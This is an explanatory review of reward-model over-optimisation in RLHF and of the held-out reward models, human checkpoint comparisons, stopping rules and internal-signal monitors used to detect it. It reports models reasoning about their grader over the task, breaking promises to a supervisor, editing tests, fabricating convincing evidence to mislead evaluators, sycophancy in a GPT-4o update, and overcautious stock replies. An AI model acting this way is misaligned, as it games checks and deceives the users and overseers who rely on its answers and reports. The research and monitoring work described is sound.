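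Policies trained against the Qwen proxy made things up almost every time. Those trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped, but they also stopped answering real questions and typically explained how to look the answer up instead. Neither proxy could check facts. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen proxy scored invented specifics 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The Llama proxy gave them no such bonus when scoring the Qwen policy's answers, and scored them about half a standard deviation lower after that policy was trained.

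A proxy's failure to penalise a flaw was not enough for training to make that flaw more common. Both proxies gave an answer about the same score whether or not it adopted a wrong suggestion from the user, although the gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for answers that did. The policies were sycophantic before training and stayed about as sycophantic after it. This fits the advantage rule above, under which training makes a response more common only if it scores better than the alternatives.

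The reason the two proxies differed is less clear. The reinforcement-learning runs used only one trained proxy from each family, and matching their accuracy meant training the Qwen proxy on far less data. The difference may be due to the data or to chance as much as to the family. Still, the result shows that policies can learn very different things from two reward models that make the same number of mistakes on a test set.

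#### Length and formatting

Wang and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the responses and rescored them to see which features earned the unbacked reward. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unbacked gain when both policy and proxy were Qwen, and for 8% when a Llama policy trained against the Qwen proxy. Under the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4% and lists of outside resources for about 5%. All eight removal rules together explained between 6% and 30%.

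For length, they compared answers to the same prompt from runs that differed only in their random seed. Length was associated with 14% to 30% of the unbacked gain. The share was largest for the Qwen policy trained against the Llama proxy, where the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens. This estimate is correlational and overlaps with the effect of formatting. Length and formatting together explain at most about half of the unbacked gain, so removing both biases would leave much of the problem.

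The policy learned to exploit formatting during reinforcement learning. In the Qwen-on-Qwen runs, formatting's share of the unbacked gain was −20% at step 100 and 35% at step 600. Best-of-n showed no unbacked gain from formatting. This supports the distinction between selecting and intervening, but it is in tension with the finding in *From Lists to Emojis* that best-of-n exploits format easily. Perhaps the result depends on how much formatting the starting model already produces.

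The same pattern appears in larger public models. In Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, the share of responses with this kind of formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training. It then stayed flat through the final stage, which used verifiable rewards.

#### Kinship

Wang and colleagues found that proxy reward models favoured responses from policies built on the same pretrained model, but found no extra exploitation by those policies. The proxies gave these same-family responses an unjustified bonus of 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, nearly all of it present before any selection. At a KL of 4 nats under reinforcement learning, the capture index differed by only 0.002 between same-family and mixed pairs, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.10. A bonus that applies equally to everything a policy writes cancels out when training compares the policy's responses with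 each other.

The amount of preference data mattered far more. At best-of-64, the average capture index was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000.

*RewardBench 2* suggests the opposite about lineage, because PPO results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy had different base models or when their training prompts differed. Wang and colleagues trained every proxy on responses from all three families, so no proxy had to score an unfamiliar style of writing, which may explain part of the disagreement. The two studies also measured different things, and a mismatched reward model can improve the policy less without being easier to exploit.

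#### Audits

Wang and colleagues then used some gold rewards in training. Each response had probability p of receiving its gold reward, minus a penalty on any unbacked reward above a tolerance, instead of the proxy reward. They varied p and the size of the penalty together to keep the expected penalty constant, and had the separate judges compare the final policies with the starting one.

Without audits, the trained policy won 66.6% of comparisons. Auditing 2% of responses with a severe penalty raised this only to 67.2%. These rare, severe penalties produced very large negative updates, so a few responses dominated the learning signal. Auditing 5% with a smaller penalty raised the win rate to 70.9%, and auditing 20% with a mild penalty raised it to 71.4%. Training on gold reward alone reached 75.7%.

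Targeted audits checked a response when the policy's own proxy gave it a much higher score than the proxy from the other family did. They reached 73.1%, but partly because they checked 8.2% of responses instead of the planned 5%. Per audit, they did about as well as random audits. The policy may also have adapted to the rule, since 3.7% more responses than expected had a disagreement just under the threshold, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. However, the interval for that difference includes zero.

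### A habit in production

Exploitation can also appear as a quirk that nobody would think to test for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. It rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate per response elsewhere.

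OpenAI compared training outputs that contained creature words with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. Playful writing sometimes mentions goblins, and adding a goblin is easier than writing playfully, so this looks like the causal mechanism, though OpenAI doesn't use the term.

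The habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, where the reward applied. As creature words became more common under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop, in which outputs with the habit enter the data for later supervised fine-tuning and make the next model more likely to produce it. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

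OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of the creatures. An occasional mention of a goblin does little harm, but a more harmful habit could spread the same way. Checking the reward only on the prompts where it applied would have missed most of the spread.

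### Deliberate gaming

None of this requires a policy to represent its grader. A policy can drift into long answers or goblins because they scored well. The adversarial mechanism requires an agent that responds to the measure itself. In the story of the colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, for example, people bred cobras to collect the bounty. In RLHF, the policy would have to represent what its grader rewards and optimise for that instead of the task.

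In 2022, Gao and colleagues assumed that their policies were too weak to actively manipulate the reward model. The small policies in the rent-seeking experiments are consistent with this assumption, since a search of their outputs found no text addressed to the grader. The assumption no longer looks safe for stronger models.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested OpenAI's o3 at several points in a reinforcement-learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In an example from the accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned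 about the grader and returned 4.

Such cases are easy to find, but counting them is hard because a model may act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, or recognise the prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented articles, memos and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, want the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader's preferences first. The conflict matters because a model told only about the grader might reasonably infer that users want the same thing.

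Across 14 coding evaluations, the late checkpoint tended to side with the grader more than the early checkpoint did, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The same trend appeared when honesty was at stake. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

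Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks, where it learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, this version shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training increased Kimi K2.5's shift from 2 points to 15.

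The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Because the grader in those documents was an automated code grader rather than a learned model of human preferences, the experiments show a disposition to follow the grader, but they don't show a policy learning to exploit errors in a reward model.

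If a policy that could already predict what its grader rewards were trained against a learned reward model, I would expect the reward model's accuracy to be an even weaker safeguard. An ordinary policy has to sample a response that the reward model overrates before training can reinforce it, so errors on very rare responses do little damage at first. A policy that can predict the rewards could produce those responses without first finding them by chance.

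## How can independent checks show that a run has gone too far?

The training score can keep rising while the answers get worse, so a check must rely on evidence that isn't used to train the policy. Developers can score the policy with a second reward model, ask people to compare saved versions of it (checkpoints), or test it on tasks with known answers. They can also watch the KL divergence, although it doesn't measure quality. Developers can run a second reward model every few steps, but most can afford human comparisons at only a few checkpoints.

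### A second reward model

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used PPO to train policies against one model and scored the policies' responses with the other throughout the run. The second model did not influence training, so it worked much like a test set in ordinary machine learning.

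At first the two scores agreed closely. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the reward model used for training gave the higher average. The same divergence eventually appeared in policies of every size from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. To make the scores comparable, the team calculated each model's average score on a shared set of several thousand held-out samples and subtracted it from that model's scores. This gives the models the same zero point but not the same scale, so the averages can still diverge because one model spreads its scores more widely.

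The warning sign is a held-out score that levels off or falls while the training score keeps rising. The split between the two scores at 150,000 samples is weaker evidence, because the gap can widen while the answers are still improving.

How soon the scores diverge depends heavily on the data. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) ran a similar test with best-of-n, using pairs of reward models trained on separate parts of two public preference datasets. The two models' scores stayed close on Anthropic's data until n was large, but on the other dataset, SHP, they diverged from about n = 4 onwards.

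Running this check takes little compute, but it uses up preference data that could have improved the reward model used in training. With a large dataset, the loss is small. In the rule fitted by Aouad and colleagues, peak quality depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and going from 300,000 comparisons to 150,000 lowers that square root by less than 3%. A developer with only 4,000 comparisons would lose more, because halving them leaves 2,000, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

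#### Shared errors

The held-out model can miss over-optimisation if it makes the same mistakes as the training model. Suppose that each model's score is the sum of true quality, an error that both models share, and an error of its own, and that these three parts are independent and normally distributed with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Selecting responses that score 2 points higher on the training model then raises true quality by 1 point and the held-out score by 1.5, according to the noise formula in the previous section. The developers would see a shortfall of 0.5 points when the real one is 1. If all the error were shared, they would see no shortfall.

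Bai and colleagues call their own experiments inconclusive for this reason, and one of their examples shows how such an error can arise. Someone asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other claims to have done the search and confidently explains the system, but gives the wrong number of electors. Anthropic's reward models scored the second answer much higher. A new model trained on choices by the same labellers could easily make the same mistake, since fluent, detailed answers usually are better. Reward models that share pretraining also tend to make correlated errors, as Wang and colleagues note in their review of work on ensembles.

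A judge from another model family is trained differently, so it should share fewer errors with the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* used one to track the rubric-based runs described earlier. Every 20 steps, the team graded the same test answers with both the training judge, GPT-4o mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude, the stronger judge, cost 20 times as much per token, which was too expensive for grading every training response but affordable for periodic checks. On the medical questions, the gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

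The team draws no conclusion from the size of that gap, because a judge that is stricter by a fixed amount would produce a lower curve of the same shape. But a fixed difference in strictness can't explain why one curve fell while the other rose after step 240. This argument fails if the stronger judge's own errors change as the policy changes, so the team also looked at which criteria the training judge had wrongly passed, and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

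### Human comparisons of checkpoints

In a blind comparison, labellers see two responses to the same prompt without knowing which model wrote which, and choose the better one. Developers can track a run by comparing each checkpoint with the same model, such as the reference model. If the win rate falls from one checkpoint to the next while the proxy reward rises, that is a warning sign that the run has gone too far.

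Small falls are expensive to detect. Suppose that one checkpoint truly beats the reference model 60% of the time and a later one 55%. The developers want an 80% chance of noticing the difference (the power of the test), and only a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. The number of comparisons each checkpoint needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. For a fall from 60% to 55%, the sum in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.2475 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 1,530. Following ten checkpoints takes 15,300 comparisons, or 765 hours at three minutes each. To detect a fall half as large, from 60% to 57.5%, each checkpoint would need about 6,080 comparisons.

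Comparing two checkpoints directly takes far fewer comparisons than measuring each against the reference model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a checkpoint that beats the reference 60% of the time should beat one that does so 55% of the time in about 55.1% of direct contests. Telling 55.1% from an even split takes about 750 comparisons in total, against 3,060 when the two checkpoints are measured separately. But preferences need not be transitive, so direct contests between neighbouring checkpoints may not reliably show how quality changes over the whole run.

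These figures assume independent comparisons. If labellers judge five pairs of responses for each prompt, and judgements on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the number of comparisons needed per checkpoint grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2, from 1,530 to about 2,750. Careless labelling also increases the number needed. If a fifth of the judgements are random guesses, win rates of 60% and 55% shrink to 58% and 54%, which raises the number from 1,530 to about 2,410.

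Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one when there is no real difference. Comparing every later checkpoint with the best so far makes the problem worse, because the best measured win rate is probably inflated by luck, so later measurements will tend to be lower even if quality hasn't changed. Re-measuring the apparent peak with fresh comparisons removes that bias.

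During RLHF, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to two models at once and choose the better reply at each turn. They converted these choices to Elo scores and compared them with the scores that the reward model predicted, at about 174 Elo points for each point of reward. The policies improved according to the crowdworkers' choices, but by much less than predicted.

Only part of that shortfall was due to exploitation of the reward model. The predictions came from held-out prompts that continued existing conversations, while the crowdworkers started new conversations with the models. When the team scored those new conversations with the reward model, a significant part of the shortfall disappeared. A fair check therefore needs human judgements and reward-model scores for the same responses.

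Even a large, blind comparison measures only what the labellers notice. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of pairs. Anthropic told the crowdworkers to reward honesty but didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred responses with broken web links. Collecting more comparisons would measure that preference more precisely without correcting it.

### Evaluations with a stopping rule

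Downstream evaluations test the policy on particular tasks, such as answering benchmark questions. They run automatically, so developers can add a rule that ends training when the score falls. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule for cloud platforms where many customers fine-tune models. If a run's score falls in two consecutive evaluations, the platform stops the run, frees its processors and keeps the best checkpoint.

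Zhang and colleagues tested the rule only in a simulator. They designed 60% of the simulated RLHF runs to peak between 55% and 75% of the way through and then lose quality, and the other 40% to keep improving, apart from noise. They evaluated each run after every 15% of its planned length, and did not include its type in the stopping rules' inputs.

In the table, precision is the share of stopped runs that were over-optimising. Recall is the share of over-optimising runs that the rule stopped. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy runs that the rule stopped.

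| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation score falls twice in a row | 98% | 99% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57% | 38% | 25% |
| Every RLHF run stops at 65% of its length | 57% | 100% | 65% |

The rule based on training loss did badly because the simulated loss levelled off at a similar point in healthy and over-optimising runs. The false-positive rates seem to include other kinds of fine-tuning job among the healthy runs. If only healthy RLHF runs were counted, a rule that stops every RLHF run would have a false-positive rate of 100%, and the 1.5% rate would rise to a little over 2%.

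EvalStop's high scores mostly confirm that two falls in a row are a good sign of decline when every curve either rises steadily or peaks and then declines. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is replaying the rule on real training records. They did test the rule at different noise levels, and it performed gradually worse as the noise increased. For scale, the table below adds the number of pass-or-fail questions that would give the same noise at 50% accuracy.

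| Noise (standard deviation) | Equivalent number of questions | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 280 | 97% | 98% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 91% | 89% | 7% |
| 0.08 | 39 | 85% | 77% | 12% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 81% | 70% | 14% |

The rule saved more compute when evaluations were more frequent. It saved 24% of the planned compute with an evaluation after every 5% of a run, and 10% at the default interval of 15%. At 30% it saved less than 1%, because the run was nearly over by the time the score had fallen twice. Requiring more falls also reduced the savings. At the default interval, a rule that waited for four falls in a row stopped only two of the 200 simulated jobs.

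In real runs, quality often levels off instead of rising to the end, which the simulator leaves out. If scores on a plateau differ only by independent noise, any three in a row have a one-in-six chance of showing two straight falls, because all six orders are equally likely. The chance of this happening at least once is 52% over six evaluations and 97% over twenty. Stopping on a true plateau loses little, since the answers are no longer improving. But the stop isn't evidence that quality was falling, and the rule would also end a run whose improvement had only paused.

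A real fall in the score can have a simple cause. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, with a hand-built reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the share of responses with an answer in the required format fell from 90% to 11%. The responses had grown to fill the 256-token limit, and the answer was supposed to come last, so many answers may have been cut off. The fall in accuracy correctly showed that the policy had become useless, but only reading the responses could show why. A separate monitoring score based on the same surface features helped little because length dominated it and pushed it close to its maximum.

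### KL divergence as a gauge

Training code can report the KL divergence at every step from log-probabilities that it usually computes anyway. With the reward model and training method fixed, gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both policy sizes that Gao and colleagues tried. A developer could therefore train a small policy with the intended reward model and method, find the KL at which independent measures peak, and check the larger policy more often as it approaches that value. Because this extrapolates from two GPT-3 models, the small policy's peak isn't enough evidence to decide when to stop training the larger one.

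No fixed KL value is safe for every run, because the KL at which quality peaks depends on the reward model. In *Dataset Featurization*, the reward models trained on SHP already disagreed at best-of-4, which has a KL of at most 0.64 nats.

A low KL reading doesn't rule out over-optimisation either. At three early checkpoints in Sahoo and Shenk's run, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 44% and then 33%, while the logged KL stayed below 0.01. They don't give the unit. If the figure is an average per token, as in much training code, the KL for a whole response was probably between one and two nats by the third checkpoint. That is still small, but it is much larger than the logged figure, so a threshold copied from another project can mislead if the units differ.

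The average KL also doesn't show which prompts the policy has moved on. An average of 2 nats could come from 2 nats on every prompt, or from 0.5 nats on 95% of prompts and about 30 on the rest. An early policy at Anthropic behaved unevenly in this way. It often gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising users to seek therapy when they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness while under-optimising for helpfulness. Reporting KL and quality separately for each type of prompt makes such differences easier to see.

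### When people approve of worse answers

An independent check can fail if the policy learns to satisfy the people who perform it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers: answering questions about long passages, with an argument for the chosen answer, and writing programs. The researchers trained the question-answering policy against two reward models, one specific to the task and one based on general chat preferences. The programming reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

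They then asked human evaluators to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. The evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, could run the programs on their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements. The last column of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
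|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that training was working. The evaluators weren't trying less hard, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained policy argued for wrong answers more consistently and fabricated more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. (Wen, Zhong and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activations, but did little better than chance.)

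#### The dispute over the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the original training code and found that it cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens. In 86–88% of the question-answering examples, this left the policy without enough information to find the right answer. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

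They then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward increased. To see how much the passage mattered, they kept the other changes and cut the text again. Accuracy no longer fell, but the policy did little better than chance.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic because human evaluators often can't read a whole source either, which fairly describes much human oversight. But they presented the result as a product of standard RLHF, and a developer would normally make sure the policy could see the text it was answering questions about.

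Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They found that truncation was milder in the programming task, affecting roughly a third of the prompts, and doubted that it explained most of the effect there. The human results therefore still show that people can approve of a policy more even when it has not become more correct, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens when the policy and the reward model have the information they need.

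*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. But empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language also became more common on a marketplace test set. Satisfaction and honesty need separate measures, because one can improve while the other declines.

#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that had passed several checks, then withdrew it within days. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release it.

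The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the user ratings probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

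Before OpenAI launched the new model, offline evaluations generally looked good, as did A/B tests with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's deployment process had no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of the positive results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

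The A/B tests were not fully independent of the reward, because they used measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, and thumbs-up ratings had just been added to the reward. If users rate agreeable answers highly, training on their ratings produces more such answers, which then look like an improvement in an A/B test. Testing with new users and new conversations doesn't remove this bias. OpenAI's account contains no reward or quality curves, so readers can't tell from it whether an earlier checkpoint would have been better or whether the combination of rewards was wrong from the start.

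OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and would block launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests looked good. The two changes complement each other because an evaluation can measure a known fault at every checkpoint, but someone has to notice the fault before writing the evaluation. In this case, the testers came closest to noticing it.

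## Can warning signs be found without an independent measure of quality?

Human comparisons, held-out reward models and benchmark questions all use information from outside the training run, and developers pay for it each time. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of reward-model exploitation in the responses or in the networks' internal numbers, which training code could check at every step. These signs show that the policy has changed, but it is hard to tell whether the change comes from exploitation or from successful training.

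### Length, entropy, repetition and reward variance

Response length is the easiest thing to monitor, but it is an unreliable sign of falling quality. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO on a task prone to length bias, and its average output grew from 142 to 341 tokens. Yet the longer outputs matched the reference summaries slightly better, and GPT-4o preferred them to the starting model's outputs 56% of the time. Quality can also fall while length is kept under control. When Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added a length penalty to PPO in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, the win rate still declined late in training. They attribute this to habits that length doesn't capture, such as excessive caution.

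Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39 nats. If one of them rises to 97% and the others fall to 1% each, the entropy drops to 0.17. A steep fall across whole responses can mean the policy has settled on a template. But entropy also falls when the policy is learning something useful, because training shifts probability towards high-scoring responses.

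A repetition monitor might count how many four-word sequences have already occurred in the same response. Miao and colleagues print two responses that exploit the reward model. The monitor would catch the first, an answer about Christmas traditions that ends in a long string of good wishes, one of which repeats an earlier one almost word for word. It would probably miss the second, an answer about soil for cacti that drifts into advice on moving succulents outdoors.

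Reward variance is the spread of proxy scores among several responses to one prompt. A spread near zero can mean that the policy now writes the same formulaic response every time, or that the prompt is easy and every response is fine.

A survey by Wang and colleagues compares monitoring one symptom at a time to a game of whack-a-mole. It also describes a more general test, by Shihab and colleagues, which edits the policy's responses during training. Some edits change only the formatting and others damage the meaning. If the formatting edits change the proxy score more than the damaging edits do, recent gains in that score are suspect.

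### InfoRM

In 2024, Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *InfoRM*, proposed a reward model whose internal representation doubles as a detector. They train it to maximise

I(S; Y) − λ · I(X; S | Y).

X is the text of the two responses with their prompt, and Y is the labeller's choice between them. S is a short vector, typically of 128 numbers, and the reward model computes its score from S alone. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards a vector that predicts the choice. The second penalises whatever else the vector reveals about the text, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. This trade-off is called an information bottleneck.

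Neither quantity can be computed directly for long texts, so the training code uses bounds on them. For each response, a language model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every number in the vector. The code draws the vector at random from those normal distributions, and a small network turns it into a reward. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus λ times the KL divergence between those distributions and a standard normal one. For a single number, that divergence is

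½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

A number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds no penalty, but it is noise that carries no information about the response. A mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds a penalty of 2.32 nats, or 0.23 in the loss when λ is 0.1. Encoding a feature therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the preference-prediction loss by more than the penalty it adds.

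Miao and colleagues describe InfoRM's bottleneck as filtering out information irrelevant to human preference, and policies trained against InfoRM did write shorter responses. However, the bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the labels. If labellers consistently favour confident answers, it will keep information about confidence.

InfoRM generalised somewhat better than a standard reward model. With Llama 2 7B, the two were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training datasets, but InfoRM scored 68.7% on RewardBench and the standard model scored 64.9%. In a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and 25% of the labels flipped, gold reward fell late in training with the standard model but kept rising with InfoRM.

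### Measuring the outliers

Miao and colleagues plotted InfoRM's internal representations of responses from before and after RLHF. Most of the post-RLHF responses that GPT-4 had labelled as exploiting the reward model lay far from the pre-RLHF responses. Outliers in a standard reward model's internal space didn't reliably match GPT-4's labels, so the method needs an InfoRM model even when the policy trains against a different reward model.

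The first measure, the Cluster Separation Index, groups the policy's vectors into clusters. For each cluster, it multiplies the distance from the centre to the nearest vector from the reference model by the number of responses in the cluster, then adds up the results. If 900 responses form a cluster at distance 0.2 and 100 form another at distance 6, the index is 900 × 0.2 + 100 × 6 = 780. If all 1,000 were in a cluster at distance 0.2, it would be 200. In one run against a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The index depends on the number of responses and the scale of the vectors, so a threshold from one project can't be reused in another.

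Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with a statistical test:

1. Pass responses from the reference model through InfoRM, and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their vectors. This fits a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution to them.
2. For each response from the policy, with vector s, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
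3. Convert d² to a p-value, the probability that an ordinary response would lie at least that far out. For normally distributed vectors, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the vector has numbers.
4. Report the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

The Mahalanobis distance measures deviations from the mean in standard deviations, so it increases sharply with movement in directions where ordinary responses barely vary. For example, if two uncorrelated numbers have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a response that is 0.5 from the mean in both has a squared distance, d², of 0.5² + 5² = 25.25, of which 25 comes from the second number. With 128 numbers, ordinary responses have an average d² of 128, and only 1% exceed about 168.

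The test therefore flags about 1% of ordinary responses by construction. Among 1,000 ordinary responses, that is about 10, and chance alone will usually put the count between 4 and 16, so a count of 14 is no cause for concern. If 60 are flagged, the MOP is 6%, which suggests that about 5% of the responses are truly unusual. Nine or ten of those 60 are still probably ordinary.

The 1% baseline holds only if the fit is good. Miao and colleagues first drop outlying reference responses to bring the rest closer to a normal distribution, which narrows the fitted distribution. They also apply a mapping that makes exploited responses stand out more. A small sample also distorts the baseline. If developers estimate the covariance of 128 numbers from 1,000 reference responses, about 14% of new, ordinary responses will fall beyond the 1% cut-off. They can measure the real baseline by running the test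 on reference-model responses left out of the fit.

In the published runs that trained a policy against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and rose sharply later. Using MOP to decide when to stop such a run produced policies that GPT-4 preferred to those trained with a KL penalty, on two sets of prompts.

#### IBL: the distance as a penalty

Miao and colleagues also subtract γ times the Mahalanobis distance from the reward. This penalty, called IBL regularisation, discourages responses whose InfoRM representations are unusual, but still lets the policy reword ordinary ones. They prove that the penalty amounts to assuming the worst plausible reward for each response, if the reward is a linear function of the InfoRM vector and the preference data resembles the reference model's output.

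The table gives GPT-4's verdicts for Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's two sets of test prompts.

| InfoRM with IBL compared with | Prompts | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM alone | Helpfulness | 25.8% | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| InfoRM alone | Harmlessness | 43.6% | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| InfoRM with a KL penalty | Helpfulness | 62.4% | 20.8% | 16.8% |
| InfoRM with a KL penalty | Harmlessness | 32.0% | 42.0% | 26.0% |

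IBL added little on helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM alone already seemed to prevent exploitation. It helped more on harmlessness prompts, where some exploitation remained. Its advantage over a KL penalty was larger on helpfulness prompts, perhaps because the penalty holds back useful changes there.

### Energy loss

The energy-loss signal comes from the policy itself and needs no special reward model. For each token, Miao and colleagues add up the absolute values of the numbers entering the network's final layer and subtract the same sum for the numbers leaving it. If (3, −2, 1) goes in and (1, −1, 0.5) comes out, the energy loss is 6 − 2.5, or 3.5. They then average the energy loss over all tokens in the response.

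Energy loss rose during PPO in all four models tested, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it rose most in responses labelled as exploiting the reward model. Responses with very high energy loss also depended less on their prompts, as measured by how much harder a response is to predict without its prompt. A stock reply scores low on this measure because removing the question barely changes how predictable it is.

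The supporting theorem is weaker than the experiments. It sets an upper limit on how much responses can depend on their prompts, based on how far each response's energy loss is from the model's average. A response contributes less to the limit as its energy loss rises towards the average, but more as it rises above the average, a case that Miao and colleagues don't resolve. Exploited responses have unusually high energy loss, so they probably fall into this unresolved case. A second theorem bases the limit on the size of the final layer's output, which does shrink during training, but a lower limit doesn't mean that dependence on the prompt must fall.

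EPPO, a modified version of PPO, reduces the reward by a multiple of the change in energy loss. With Llama 3 8B on general instructions and GPT-4 as the judge, EPPO won 51% of comparisons against PPO with a KL penalty and lost 20%. With two human annotators as judges, it won 49% and lost 19%.

### An auditor trained against an attacker

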